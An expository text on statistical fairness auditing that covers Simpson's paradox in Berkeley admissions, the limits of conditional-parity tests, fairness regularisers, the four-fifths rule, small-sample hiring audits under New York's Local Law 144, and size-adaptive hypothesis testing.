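A group's overall admission rate is the average of its rates in each department, weighted by the share of the group that applies there. Two groups can therefore have the same rate in every department but different overall rates, if they apply to the departments in different proportions. Bickel and colleagues illustrate this with two invented departments. Machismatics admits half of its 400 male applicants and half of its 200 female applicants, and social warfare admits a third of its 150 men and a third of its 450 women. Overall, 45 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women get in.

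Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a difference between groups disappears or reverses once they split the data by another variable. The textbook *Statistics* (1998), by Freedman, Pisani and Purves, shows it in Berkeley's six largest departments:

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
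| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

About half the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, while 93 per cent of the women applied to the other four. If each of the six departments had admitted women at the same rate as men, the women's overall admission rate would still have been 30 per cent.

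Freedman and colleagues control for department by applying men's and women's admission rates in each department to the same mix of applicants, everyone who applied to the six departments. This gives 39 per cent for men and 43 per cent for women, so the gap reverses. But nearly all of the women's four-point advantage comes from department A. If the departments are weighted by where women applied, A counts for much less and the two rates are equal. The size of an adjusted gap, and sometimes its direction, depends on how the departments are weighted.

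### A pooled test

Bickel and colleagues wanted a single test for the whole campus that allowed for differences between departments, so they used one that the statisticians Cochran, Mantel and Haenszel had developed for other purposes. For each department, they multiplied the number of women applicants by the department's overall admission rate to get the number of women it would admit if it ignored sex. They then subtracted this from the number of women it actually admitted, and added up the differences across departments.

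They left out five departments that had only one applicant each. The other 96 would have admitted 1,432.9 women if they had ignored sex, and they admitted 1,493, a surplus of about 60. To judge whether this could be chance, the test divides the square of the total by the sum over departments of

men × women × admitted × rejected / (N²(N − 1)),

where N is the number of applicants to the department. This sum is the variance that the total would have if each department picked its successful applicants without regard to sex. The result was 8.55, which means that the surplus was 2.9 standard deviations from zero. Chance would produce a difference that large, in either direction, about 3 times in 1,000. In the four previous years the differences were +24, −4, +25 and +7 women, all small enough to be chance.

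The 1973 decisions therefore violated independence, to the disadvantage of women, but came close to satisfying conditional parity given department. The pooled test adds up surpluses and shortfalls, so biases in opposite directions can cancel out. If machismatics had admitted 250 men and 50 women, and social warfare 200 women and no men, the total would have been zero. When Bickel and colleagues combined the departments' results in a way that prevents cancellation, they found more deviation from parity than chance would easily explain. One method put the probability of so large a deviation arising by chance at 2.9 per cent, and another put it at 0.06 per cent. A version that tested only for bias against women found none.

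How close the decisions came to conditional parity also depends on the measure. Ritov and colleagues define approximate conditional parity as holding when the distributions for any two groups are within some distance ε of each other at every value of Z. Among the six largest departments, ε would have to be at least 0.20, because department A admitted women at a rate 20 percentage points higher than men's. The average absolute gap across these departments, weighted by number of applicants, is about 6 points.

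Conditional parity does not imply independence, and independence does not imply conditional parity either. Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, give the opposite of the Berkeley case:

| Income | Men approved | Women approved | Share of male applicants | Share of female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
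| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Overall | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

This lender approves half the men and half the women, so its decisions satisfy independence. But at every level of income, a woman is 20 percentage points less likely than a man to get a loan. The overall rates match only because the women who apply have higher incomes than the men.

### The argument for permitted variables

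A department chooses among its applicants but has little control over who applies. If machismatics and social warfare had to equalise Berkeley's overall admission rates for men and women, at least one of them would have to favour women over equally promising men, or the university would have to move places from one subject to the other. Grazioso and colleagues note that researchers call independence a non-conservative criterion, because enforcing it often requires changing the status quo. That may be a good reason for a university to adopt independence as a goal, but independence is a poor test of whether an admissions committee treats men and women differently. Bickel and colleagues warn that federal agencies looking only at the overall figures would have felt justified in withholding research money from Berkeley.

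The same argument applies to loans. Income differs between racial groups, so a lender whose decisions must be independent of race has to ignore some of what it knows about income. Conditional parity given income requires only that decisions be independent of race among applicants with the same income.

One objection is that this criterion is either unnecessary or harmful. If race predicts nothing about repayment once income is known, an accurate model will ignore it anyway. If race does predict something, the criterion makes the lender discard information. The main reply is that an auditor often can't tell whether a complicated model is as accurate as it could be, but can compare its scores for people with the same income. This comparison would also help reveal when lenders give race more weight than is justified even commercially, as they sometimes have. The objection is still right that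 the criterion can reduce accuracy.

The choice of Z determines how strict the criterion is. If Z contains every input the model uses, and the model doesn't use the protected attribute, then everyone with the same Z gets the same score. Conditional parity then holds automatically, as Ritov and colleagues point out. In that case the criterion amounts to fairness through unawareness, which a lender can satisfy while scoring people by postcode.

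### When the permitted variable carries discrimination

Bickel and colleagues thought that bias still affected women's chances of an academic career, but that it arose earlier, when schools and families "shunted" girls towards certain fields. The departments that were easier to enter tended to require more mathematics, and fewer women had the preparation. The subjects that women chose were more crowded and less well funded, and often led to worse jobs. Conditioning on department removes all of this from the comparison, so the result largely clears the admissions committees in 1973 but cannot show whether the schools treated girls fairly.

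Comparing admission rates within departments clears the admissions committees of discrimination only if the men and women applying to each department were equally well qualified. Bickel and colleagues assumed they were, since checking test scores and grades would have been very difficult. If the women were better qualified on average, equal admission rates would conceal discrimination against them.

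In other cases the permitted variable is a faulty measurement. *BaBE* (Binkyte, Gorla and Palamidessi, 2024) gives two examples. American colleges use the SAT, a standardised test, to judge ability, but Black students are less likely to pay to retake it, and retaking usually raises the score. Health systems use patients' past spending to judge how ill they are, but Black patients spend less on care at the same level of illness. A hospital that conditions on spending can satisfy conditional parity while giving Black patients less help than equally ill white patients.

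The proposed remedy is to estimate the true variable, E, and base decisions on that. This requires separate data on how the measurement Z depends on E in each group. For example, suppose a detailed study finds that 80 per cent of able Greens and 50 per cent of able Blues pass a test, as do 20 per cent of other Greens and 10 per cent of other Blues. In a new town, 50 per cent of Greens and 30 per cent of Blues pass. If a share e of the Greens is able, then 0.8e + 0.2(1 − e) = 0.5, so e is one half. For the Blues, 0.5e + 0.1(1 − e) = 0.3, which also gives one half. The groups are equally able despite their different pass rates. By Bayes's rule, a Green who fails has a 20 per cent chance of being able and a Blue who fails has a 36 per cent chance.

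When E and Z have more than two values, Binkyte and colleagues find the distribution of E with expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between guessing each person's E and updating the overall distribution. It worked well on synthetic data and on an American health survey. The detailed study is difficult in practice because someone has to measure true ability or true health without the bias that affects the usual measure. The relation between E and Z also has to be the same in the new population as in the study.

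*Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) notes that earlier work takes permissible variables from law or from knowledge of the field, because the mathematical condition alone cannot justify which variables to use. Whether department is permissible depends on how freely applicants chose it and whether the university should answer for the constraints on their choices. People can disagree about this even if they agree on every admission rate at Berkeley.

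### When the permitted variables reveal the group

A lender could also defend itself by asking for a long list of permitted variables. Each may be reasonable, but together they can identify an applicant's race, as browsing histories can identify gender. If Z determines the group exactly, everyone with the same value of Z belongs to the same group, and there is nobody from another group to compare them with. Any score then satisfies conditional parity, including one that gives every Green 700 and every Blue 500. Ritov and colleagues call the criterion vacuous when Z includes proxies such as zip code.

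In practice the problem is usually one of degree. If 98 per cent of the people at some value of Z are Green, an auditor can still compare them with the other 2 per cent, but the comparison rests on very few Blues. In Department B at Berkeley, 560 men and only 25 women applied. The department admitted 68 per cent of the women, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 50 to 86 per cent, so the data is compatible with substantial bias in either direction.

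Even without proxies, each addition to Z divides the applicants further. Berkeley's 12,763 applications would spread out as follows if an auditor also conditioned on grades and test scores, each in five bands, and then divided each sex into four ethnic groups:

| Comparison | Cells | Average applicants per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women overall | 2 | 6,382 |
| Within department | 202 | 63 |
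| Also within grade band | 1,010 | 13 |
| Also within test-score band | 5,050 | 2.5 |
| Also divided by ethnic group | 20,200 | 0.6 |

Adding grades and test scores would help test the assumption that men and women were equally qualified, but it would leave two or three people in the average cell. Bickel and colleagues ran short of data even without them. When a department has very few women applicants, they write, the evidence for deciding between no bias and gross bias "is really worthless". To look for bias in individual departments, they combined five years of data for each. Two of 94 departments then stood out for admitting too few women, 16 fewer than expected in one and 40 fewer in the other. In one, the likely cause was a drive to recruit ethnic minorities, since most of the minority students it admitted were men.

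The pooled test handles small cells better because it combines evidence from many departments. But a department contributes nothing unless it has at least one male and one female applicant. If Z is continuous, such as income measured to unlimited precision, no two applicants share a value. Each cell then has only one person and contributes nothing, like the five departments that Bickel and colleagues left out.

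### A theorem on what no test can do

Shah and Peters (2019) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that, without further assumptions, no test can avoid this problem by comparing people with similar incomes.

A test of conditional parity takes a sample and either raises an alarm or doesn't. Its false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when conditional parity holds, and its power is the probability of an alarm when conditional parity fails. An auditor wants high power and a false-alarm rate of at most some small α, usually 5 per cent. The auditor doesn't know the true distribution, so the limit on false alarms has to hold for every distribution that satisfies conditional parity.

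Let H be the set of all joint distributions of R, A and Z, with Z continuous, for which R ⊥ A | Z. Write ψ = 1 if the test raises the alarm. The theorem states:

If P(ψ = 1) ≤ α for every distribution P in H, then Q(ψ = 1) ≤ α for every distribution Q outside H.

A test that keeps its false-alarm rate to 5 per cent therefore detects even the most blatant discrimination at most 5 per cent of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and raising the alarm at random one time in twenty. The theorem holds for every sample size, so collecting more data does not help, and it holds even if every variable has a limited range.

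To test ordinary independence between scores and group, an auditor can shuffle the group labels among all the applicants many times and count how often the gap is at least as large as in the real data. If scores are independent of group, every shuffle is as likely as the real arrangement, so the test controls the false-alarm rate whatever the distribution. To test conditional parity, the auditor may shuffle labels only among applicants with the same Z, which is impossible when Z is continuous because no two applicants share a value.

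The proof works by hiding one variable in the far decimal places of another. Suppose a lender gives Greens much higher scores than Blues with the same income, and some test detects this 90 per cent of the time. Now suppose we change everyone's recorded income very slightly, so that the tenth decimal place is odd for Greens and even for Blues. Income now reveals the group exactly, so the scores satisfy conditional parity for the trivial reason given above. But the data has barely changed, so the test will still report a violation about 90 per cent of the time, and these reports are now false alarms. A test with a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent therefore cannot have detected the original disparity 90 per cent of the time.

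A test might be designed to check the tenth decimal place, so Shah and Peters consider many encodings and show that any given test fails on at least one of them. They also add a little noise beyond the hidden digits so that income remains a continuous variable.

The theorem does not depend on violations being small. Shah and Peters show that some distributions that violate conditional parity have a total variation distance of at least 1/24 from every distribution that satisfies it. These violations are still hard to detect because a tester who doesn't know which encoding might be in use must allow for all of them, and a mixture of many encodings can be arbitrarily close to the original distribution.

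Real incomes don't have ten decimal places, and nobody thinks race is hidden in lenders' data this way. If income comes in whole dollars, the theorem doesn't strictly apply, although most cells will still contain one person or none. The theorem rules out a test that works without assumptions. An auditor who reports a violation of conditional parity given income is assuming something about how scores and groups vary with income, and should state that assumption.

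### What assumptions make possible

If Z has only a few values, the auditor can test independence at each value and combine the results. The auditor can also test it if the probability of belonging to each group given Z is known, for example because an experimenter assigned the groups at random. Otherwise, auditors usually assume smoothness, meaning that people with nearly the same Z have nearly the same average score and nearly the same chance of belonging to each group. This assumption rules out the hidden digits, because they make the share of Greens jump between 0 and 1 with each tiny step in income.

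Shah and Peters propose a test for this situation, the generalised covariance measure. Let A be 1 for Greens and 0 for Blues. The auditor first uses any suitable regression method to estimate f(Z), the average score at each income, and g(Z), the share of Greens at each income. For each applicant i, the auditor then calculates

rᵢ = (Rᵢ − f(Zᵢ)) × (Aᵢ − g(Zᵢ)).

The first factor is how far the applicant's score exceeds what is usual for that income, and the second is positive for Greens and negative for Blues. If Greens tend to score higher than Blues with the same income, the products are positive on average. The test statistic is

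T = √n × (average of the rᵢ) / (standard deviation of the rᵢ).

Under conditional parity, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so the auditor rejects parity if T is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Apart from some technical conditions, the regressions only need to be accurate enough that the product of the mean squared errors of f and g is much smaller than 1/n. With 10,000 applicants and scores from 0 to 1, this means typical errors well below 0.1 in each. With a single permitted variable, regression methods can make the errors shrink fast enough as n grows if f and g have limited slopes. With many permitted variables, they need more structure, such as only a few of the variables mattering.

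This test closely resembles the one used at Berkeley. If R is the admission decision, A is 1 for women, Z is the department, and f and g are each department's averages, then the sum of the rᵢ is the surplus of women that Bickel and colleagues calculated. The regressions extend this comparison to cases where every value of Z is different.

It also misses the same differences. The average can be zero when a lender favours Greens at low incomes and Blues at high incomes, or when its scores for the two groups have the same average at each income but different distributions. To detect such differences, the auditor has to compare whole distributions, which takes more data and stronger assumptions. Ritov and colleagues propose such a test based on kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two data points are.

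### Training a model to satisfy conditional parity

A developer who wants a model to satisfy conditional parity faces similar problems. The simplest method is to train a separate model for each value of Z and impose independence on each. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness* that when Z has many values, each model has too little data and is likely to overfit, and that when Z is continuous, the method is impossible. A developer can instead use only the permitted variables as inputs. This guarantees conditional parity, but it made the predictions much worse in the experiments of Ghassemi and colleagues.

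Most recent methods train one model on all the data and add a regulariser, a penalty for violating the criterion. Training then minimises

prediction error + λ × disparity,

where the developer chooses λ to set how much accuracy to give up for parity. The methods differ in how they measure disparity.

Xu and colleagues train a second model, called an adversary, to detect the applicant's group from Z and the main model's internal representation of the applicant. The main model learns to give the adversary as little help as possible beyond what Z already reveals. Ghassemi and colleagues prove that the resulting penalty is the average of

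max(0, P(A = 1 | representation, Z) − P(A = 1 | Z)).

The penalty is zero when conditional parity holds, but a small penalty does not guarantee a small disparity. In the simplest case, Z is empty and the representation is a yes-or-no decision. If a group makes up a share s of the population, the penalty is then s(1 − s) times the gap in approval rates. For the same gap, it is about 13 times smaller when the group is 2 per cent of the population than when it is half. During training, the penalty therefore does much less to remove a disparity that affects a small group.

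Ghassemi and colleagues penalise the gaps directly. At each value of Z, their method FairLeap calculates the Wasserstein distance between the groups' score distributions, which is how far one group's scores would have to move on average to match the other's. For a yes-or-no decision, this is the gap in approval rates. FairLeap then averages the distances over the values of Z, using weights the developer has to choose. The weights can be equal, proportional to the number of people at each value, or proportional to the average of the two groups' shares. For Berkeley's six largest departments, these choices give average gaps of 5.8, 6.4 and 6.0 percentage points, respectively. The averages would differ more if the gaps were concentrated in very small departments, which count as much as large ones under equal weights.

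A second method, FairBiT, measures disparity by how far one group's joint distribution of Z and scores must be moved to match the other's, and it weights changes in Z heavily. In the ideal version that weight is infinite. But if the groups have different distributions of Z, as men and women at Berkeley did, some people have to be moved to a different value of Z, and the disparity would be infinite however fairly each department admitted applicants. FairBiT uses a large finite weight instead. Part of its penalty can then come from comparing people with different values of Z, even though conditional parity does not require their scores to be alike.

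Ghassemi and colleagues compared both methods with earlier ones on four public datasets, covering income, drug use, law school and crime. FairBiT and FairLeap generally gave the best combinations of accuracy and parity. This is encouraging, but each method was judged partly on the measure it was built to minimise, which gave it an advantage. FairBiT was on the frontier of best trade-offs for all four datasets when judged by its own measure, as was the equally weighted version of FairLeap when judged by its own measure.

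Both methods still need several people at each value of Z, so a developer has to divide a continuous variable into bands. Narrow bands contain too few people, but wide bands can create gaps between groups that disappear when people with the same value of Z are compared. Suppose a score is the applicant's income in thousands of dollars, so it exactly satisfies conditional parity given income. If Greens in the band from 20 to 40 thousand earn 27 thousand on average and Blues earn 33 thousand, their average scores within the band differ by 6 points. A regulariser would penalise this gap even though Greens and Blues with the same income get the same score.

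## Hiring audits with few applicants

Bickel and colleagues could learn almost nothing from a Berkeley department with very few women applicants, and they could say so without reaching a conclusion about it. But an auditor usually has to judge an employer's hiring record, however short it is. American law has long treated a hiring practice as suspect if it excludes one group much more often than another, even unintentionally. Lawyers call this disparate impact or adverse impact, and an auditor needs a way to decide when a gap in hiring rates is large enough to count.

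Auditors usually apply the four-fifths rule from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. They divide each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who are hired, by the highest group's rate. The agencies generally regard a ratio below four fifths as evidence of adverse impact, and a higher ratio as no evidence of it (EEOC, 1978). Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, give the example of a benefit that goes to 67 per cent of Black applicants and 90 per cent of white applicants. The ratio is 0.74, so the practice fails. They add that computer scientists often cite the rule as evidence that a model complies with anti-discrimination law.

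The Guidelines qualify the four-fifths rule more than this use of it suggests. A ratio of selection rates below four fifths may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and the difference is not statistically significant. A ratio above four fifths may still count if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". When the figures point to adverse impact but are based on too few people to be reliable, the agencies may consider the procedure's results over a longer period, or its results when another employer used it in similar circumstances.

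The EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, an official commentary on the Guidelines, gives the example of an employer that hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20 per cent) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15 per cent), a ratio of 0.75. If one of those jobs had gone to a Black applicant instead of a white one, the Black rate would have been 20 per cent and the white rate just under 19. The agencies consider it inappropriate to act on a gap that a single different hire would reverse.

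### How often the rule is wrong

Suppose we know that an employer hires 50 per cent of applicants in the comparison group, and ten people apply from a small group. If it hires four of them, the ratio of the hiring rates is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and the employer passes. If it hires three, the ratio is 0.6 and the employer fails, so the result depends on one person. The safeguard in the commentary doesn't help here, because a fourth hire would raise the small group's rate only to 40 per cent, which is still below 50.

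Suppose the small group's true rate is also 50 per cent, so each of the ten applicants has an even chance of being hired. The 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of hiring and rejection are then equally likely. One has no hires, 10 have one, 45 have two and 120 have three. The employer therefore fails in 176 of the 1,024 patterns, or 17 per cent of the time, even though the two groups' true rates are equal. With 100 applicants, it fails only if it hires 39 or fewer, which happens about 2 per cent of the time.

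Treating the comparison rate as known makes the four-fifths rule look more reliable than it is. If the comparison group also has only ten applicants, and both true rates are 50 per cent, the ratio of the lower observed rate to the higher falls below four fifths 56 per cent of the time, and an auditor would find adverse impact against one group or the other.

*Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) studied this problem by simulating hiring decisions. The 4/5ths rule often signalled adverse impact even when the groups did not differ in the population the applicants came from. Also requiring a statistically significant difference reduced these false alarms.

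Small samples can just as easily produce the opposite error, in which an employer passes when it should fail. Suppose the small group's true hiring rate is 30 per cent and everyone else's is 50 per cent. The ratio is 0.6, which violates the four-fifths rule on any reading. With ten applicants from the small group, the employer still has a 35 per cent chance of hiring four or more of them and passing. With 100 applicants, the chance of passing falls to about 2 per cent.

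More data fixes both of these errors but not a third, which comes from the fixed threshold. An employer that hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women passes, because the ratio of the two rates is 0.84. Yet the gap of eight percentage points is more than 11 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance, and 800 more women would have been hired if their rate had matched the men's. The result also depends on how selective the employer is. Selection rates of 100 and 81 per cent pass, while rates of 2 and 1.5 per cent fail.

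### Fisher's exact test

The Guidelines use statistical significance to assess a difference but don't specify a test. The standard error formula is unreliable with ten applicants, so many analysts use Fisher's exact test for small tables, which counts the possible outcomes directly. Suppose the employer hired three of the ten applicants and ten of 20 others.

| | Hired | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
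| Small group | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 13 | 17 | 30 |

Like the pooled test at Berkeley, Fisher's test takes the totals as given: 30 applicants, ten of them from the small group, and 13 jobs. If group membership made no difference, every set of 13 people would be equally likely to get the jobs. The number of sets with exactly k people from the small group is

C(10, k) × C(20, 13 − k),

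where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. For k = 3 this is 120 × 184,756, or about 22.2 million. There are about 119.8 million sets altogether, so the probability of exactly three is 18.5 per cent. Results that are worse for the small group count too, and adding the sets with two, one or none brings the total to 26 per cent. A fair process would do this badly by the small group about one time in four, so the table is weak evidence of anything, even though its ratio of 0.6 fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin. With ten times as many people in every cell, the same rates would arise by chance less than once in a thousand.

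Fisher's test requires strong evidence from whoever alleges discrimination. If the employer hires two of the ten and the other group's record stays the same, the probability is 11.7 per cent. If it hires one, the probability is 3.7 per cent. At the usual 5 per cent level, the auditor can therefore flag the employer only if it hires one or none of the ten. The next table compares Fisher's test with the four-fifths rule. The comparison group's hiring rate is 50 per cent throughout, which for Fisher's test means ten hires out of 20.

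| Method | Alarm if the small group has | False alarms when its true rate is 50% | Disparities caught when its true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule, 10 applicants | 3 hires or fewer | 17% | 65% |
| Fisher's exact test, 10 applicants | 1 hire or none | 1% | 15% |
| Four-fifths rule, 100 applicants | 39 hires or fewer | 2% | 98% |

Fisher's test removes nearly all the false alarms, but also most of the true ones. Some of that loss is avoidable, because the test's false alarm rate here is only about 1 per cent, when 5 per cent is allowed. The rate is this low because hires come in whole numbers, so the cutoff can't fall between one hire and two.

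Collins and Morris (2008) compared several tests on small samples in *Testing for Adverse Impact When Sample Size Is Small*. They advised against Fisher's test for this reason, and found that the ordinary Z-test, which divides the gap by its standard error, did reasonably well unless the samples were extremely small. For the table above, the Z-test gives a probability of 15 per cent and Fisher's test gives 26 per cent. But all the tests had low power, and Collins and Morris concluded that significance testing is of limited value at these sizes. I don't think a cleverer test would solve this, because ten yes-or-no decisions don't hold much information.

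The Guidelines suggest collecting evidence over a longer period, which adds information. Bickel and colleagues did the same when they combined five years of admissions. This approach works if the procedure stays the same. But an employer with ten applicants a year from some group would need a decade to reach 100, and few employers keep a hiring procedure that long.

### New York's audits and the groups they leave out

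Many auditors leave out very small groups. Audits under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, are an example. An employer that uses software to substantially assist or replace hiring or promotion decisions must have an independent auditor check the tool each year, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. As in the four-fifths rule, this ratio is a category's selection rate divided by that of the category with the highest rate, but the city sets no pass mark.

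If the tool produces a score instead of a yes-or-no result, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median for all applicants. This checks the score distribution at a single point, which may be far from the employer's cut-off.

The auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The summary must then include the reason for the omission, the category's number of applicants and its selection rate. The 1978 Guidelines similarly call for yearly checks only on groups that make up at least 2 per cent of the local labour force or of the relevant workforce.

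Leaving out small categories can keep a few applicants' results from making a tool look biased against nearly everybody else. Suppose an audit covers 608 Greens, 380 Blues and 12 Reds. The tool selects 50 per cent of the Greens, 45 per cent of the Blues and nine of the 12 Reds. The Reds' 75 per cent is the highest rate, so it becomes the benchmark, and the impact ratios are 0.67 for the Greens and 0.60 for the Blues. Without the Reds, those ratios are 1 and 0.90.

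But if the tool had selected three of the 12 Reds, their impact ratio would have been 0.50, and leaving them out would have raised the lowest ratio in the audit from 0.50 to 0.90. The result would be weak evidence of discrimination, because even if the Reds' true selection rate were 50 per cent, three or fewer would be selected about 7 per cent of the time. It would still be the only evidence about the Reds, and anyone who read only the impact ratios would miss it.

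A cut-off defined as a share of the data is also a poor way to screen out unreliable rates, because a rate's reliability depends on the number of people in the category. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor may leave out a category of 1,900, even though its selection rate has a standard error of only about one percentage point. In an audit of 300 applicants, the auditor must include a category of six.

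The other common practice is to merge small groups. The Guidelines count Pacific Islanders as Asian, for example, whereas New York's categories separate them. Merging keeps everyone in the audit, but the merged rate describes neither group if the two differ. If a tool selects 20 per cent of one small group and 80 per cent of another of the same size, the merged group has a rate of 50 per cent, the same as the Greens. An auditor who decides what to merge after seeing the rates can hide a disparity. Hierarchical models, which later sections describe, are a compromise that gives each small group its own estimate but also uses data from the other groups.

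### The federal rule in late 2026

New York's law does not depend on the federal Guidelines, which the government is trying to abolish. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, declared them unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment.

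The opinion's main argument is that an employer that may be liable for a gap alone, whatever its intentions, has a reason to hire by race to close the gap. The opinion cites the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which had to choose between using a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better and throwing out the results because of race. Small samples give this argument some force. An employer that has hired three of ten applicants from a group can pass the four-fifths rule by hiring a fourth, and an employer whose true rates are equal will hire three or fewer of the ten 17 per cent of the time.

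When there are thousands of applicants, chance no longer explains a failed audit, and the dispute is about what employers should have to justify. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every job requirement has an adverse impact on some group, and that the Guidelines made employers defend reasonable requirements with elaborate studies.

The opinion does not change Title VII, which has set out the steps of a disparate-impact claim since 1991. The worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. The opinion interprets each step in the employer's favour. According to the Justice Department's summary, employers need only show that a practice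 is reasonable or useful, or that it helps to serve a valid business purpose. Statistics may still be one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination.

According to CBS News, the opinion lacks the legal weight of a court ruling but will probably make it harder for workers to succeed with complaints to the EEOC. Even before the opinion, in September 2025, there were reports that the agency would stop investigating complaints that allege only disparate impact, according to the office of Rep. Bobby Scott, a Democrat who condemned the move.

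Other agencies have followed the opinion. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets the rules for federal hiring, removed its references to the Guidelines but still requires selection methods to be job related. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the EEOC's agenda for the coming year included a proposal to rescind the Guidelines. By October the agency had sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

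Workers can still sue employers under the statute. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes how the opinion complicates employers' decision about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. Employers that keep testing still need a method that works for small groups.

### A test that adapts to the size of the group

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, replace the fixed threshold with a test that adjusts for the size of the group. They measure the gap between a group's rate of favourable decisions and the rate among everyone else. They mistakenly describe the four-fifths rule as a limit of 0.2 on this gap. The rule limits a ratio of selection rates, so at a comparison rate of 50 per cent it allows a gap of only ten percentage points. The auditor reports a violation only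 if a gap of zero is implausible given the data.

The auditor first counts the favourable and unfavourable decisions inside the group and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor uses a Wald test, calculating the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap and reporting a violation if the interval excludes zero. Ferrara and colleagues prove that this works in large samples, and that the same approach covers other measures computed from such counts, including the ratio in the four-fifths rule and the gap in approval rates among people with a good outcome.

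If any count is below 30, the auditor switches to a Bayesian test. The default prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary person to each of the four counts. A computer then draws many sets of values for the four underlying probabilities from the posterior and calculates the gap for each set. The middle 95 per cent of these gaps form a credible interval, and the auditor reports a violation if the interval excludes zero. For the employer who hired three of ten and ten of 20, the imaginary people change the estimated rates to 4/12 and 11/22. The interval runs from about 48 percentage points below the comparison rate to about 17 above, which includes zero, so the auditor cannot report a violation.

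This method also gives a minimum group size. If half of all applicants get a favourable decision, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections before the test detects a disadvantage, which matches the limit of one hire in the Fisher example. If only a tenth of all applicants succeed, as in many competitive jobs, the test can detect a disadvantage only in groups of at least 35, even if the employer rejects every member. This is because 35 people who each have a 90 per cent chance of rejection will all be rejected about 2.5 per cent of the time. Ferrara and colleagues call group sizes below the minimum the "no-power" zone, because no result there could establish discrimination.

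They tested the method on two standard datasets. In COMPAS, which contains records of American criminal defendants, the outcome is reoffending. In Adult, which contains census records, it is an income above $50,000. They trained a model on each dataset, using 20 random training and test splits, and checked every group defined by race, age, sex or a combination of these. They compared the method with a fixed limit of ten percentage points on the gap.

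In one small COMPAS group, the fixed limit signalled a violation in about half of the 20 divisions, depending on which people were in the test data, while the adaptive test never did. In one large Adult group, the adaptive test reported a violation and the fixed limit did not, since the gap stayed within ten points but was too consistent to be chance. An earlier proposal multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population, which makes gaps in small groups count for less. No single limit on that measure reproduced the adaptive test's results either.

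The intervals for four Adult groups show why the switch between tests matters. A negative gap means the model predicted a high income less often for the group than for everyone else.

| Group | People | Wald interval (points) | Bayesian interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 of "other" race | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to +48.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to +4.1 | −17.6 to +17.6 |
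| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

With hundreds of people, the two methods nearly agree. With two people, the Wald interval is far too narrow, because the model predicted a low income for both girls and the standard error formula gives no uncertainty for a rate of zero. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times, gives the same interval. The count at which the auditor switches methods matters little. Across all groups and divisions of the Adult dataset, using the Wald test whenever each count was at least one produced 1,159 violations, compared with 1,097 when each count had to be at least 30.

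An auditor can still misread the results, because groups in the no-power zone always pass. Recording them simply as "no violation" has much the same effect as leaving them out. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, describes the data in this zone as insufficient to reject fairness, which is the right way to report it. Publishing the interval makes this clear, since an interval from −19 to +49 points is little evidence of fairness. In very large groups, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant, so the Guidelines' demand for practical as well as statistical significance is still sensible there.

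The prior is a weakness too. Neither of the two girls received a favourable prediction, but the prior raises their estimated rate to (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 25 per cent. This is higher than everyone else's rate of about 20 per cent. Ferrara and colleagues also tried priors based on the training data, one of which narrowed the interval to roughly −24 to +1 points. The prior strongly affects the estimate for a group of two, but makes little difference with hundreds of people.

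## Census income data and gaps that appear by chance

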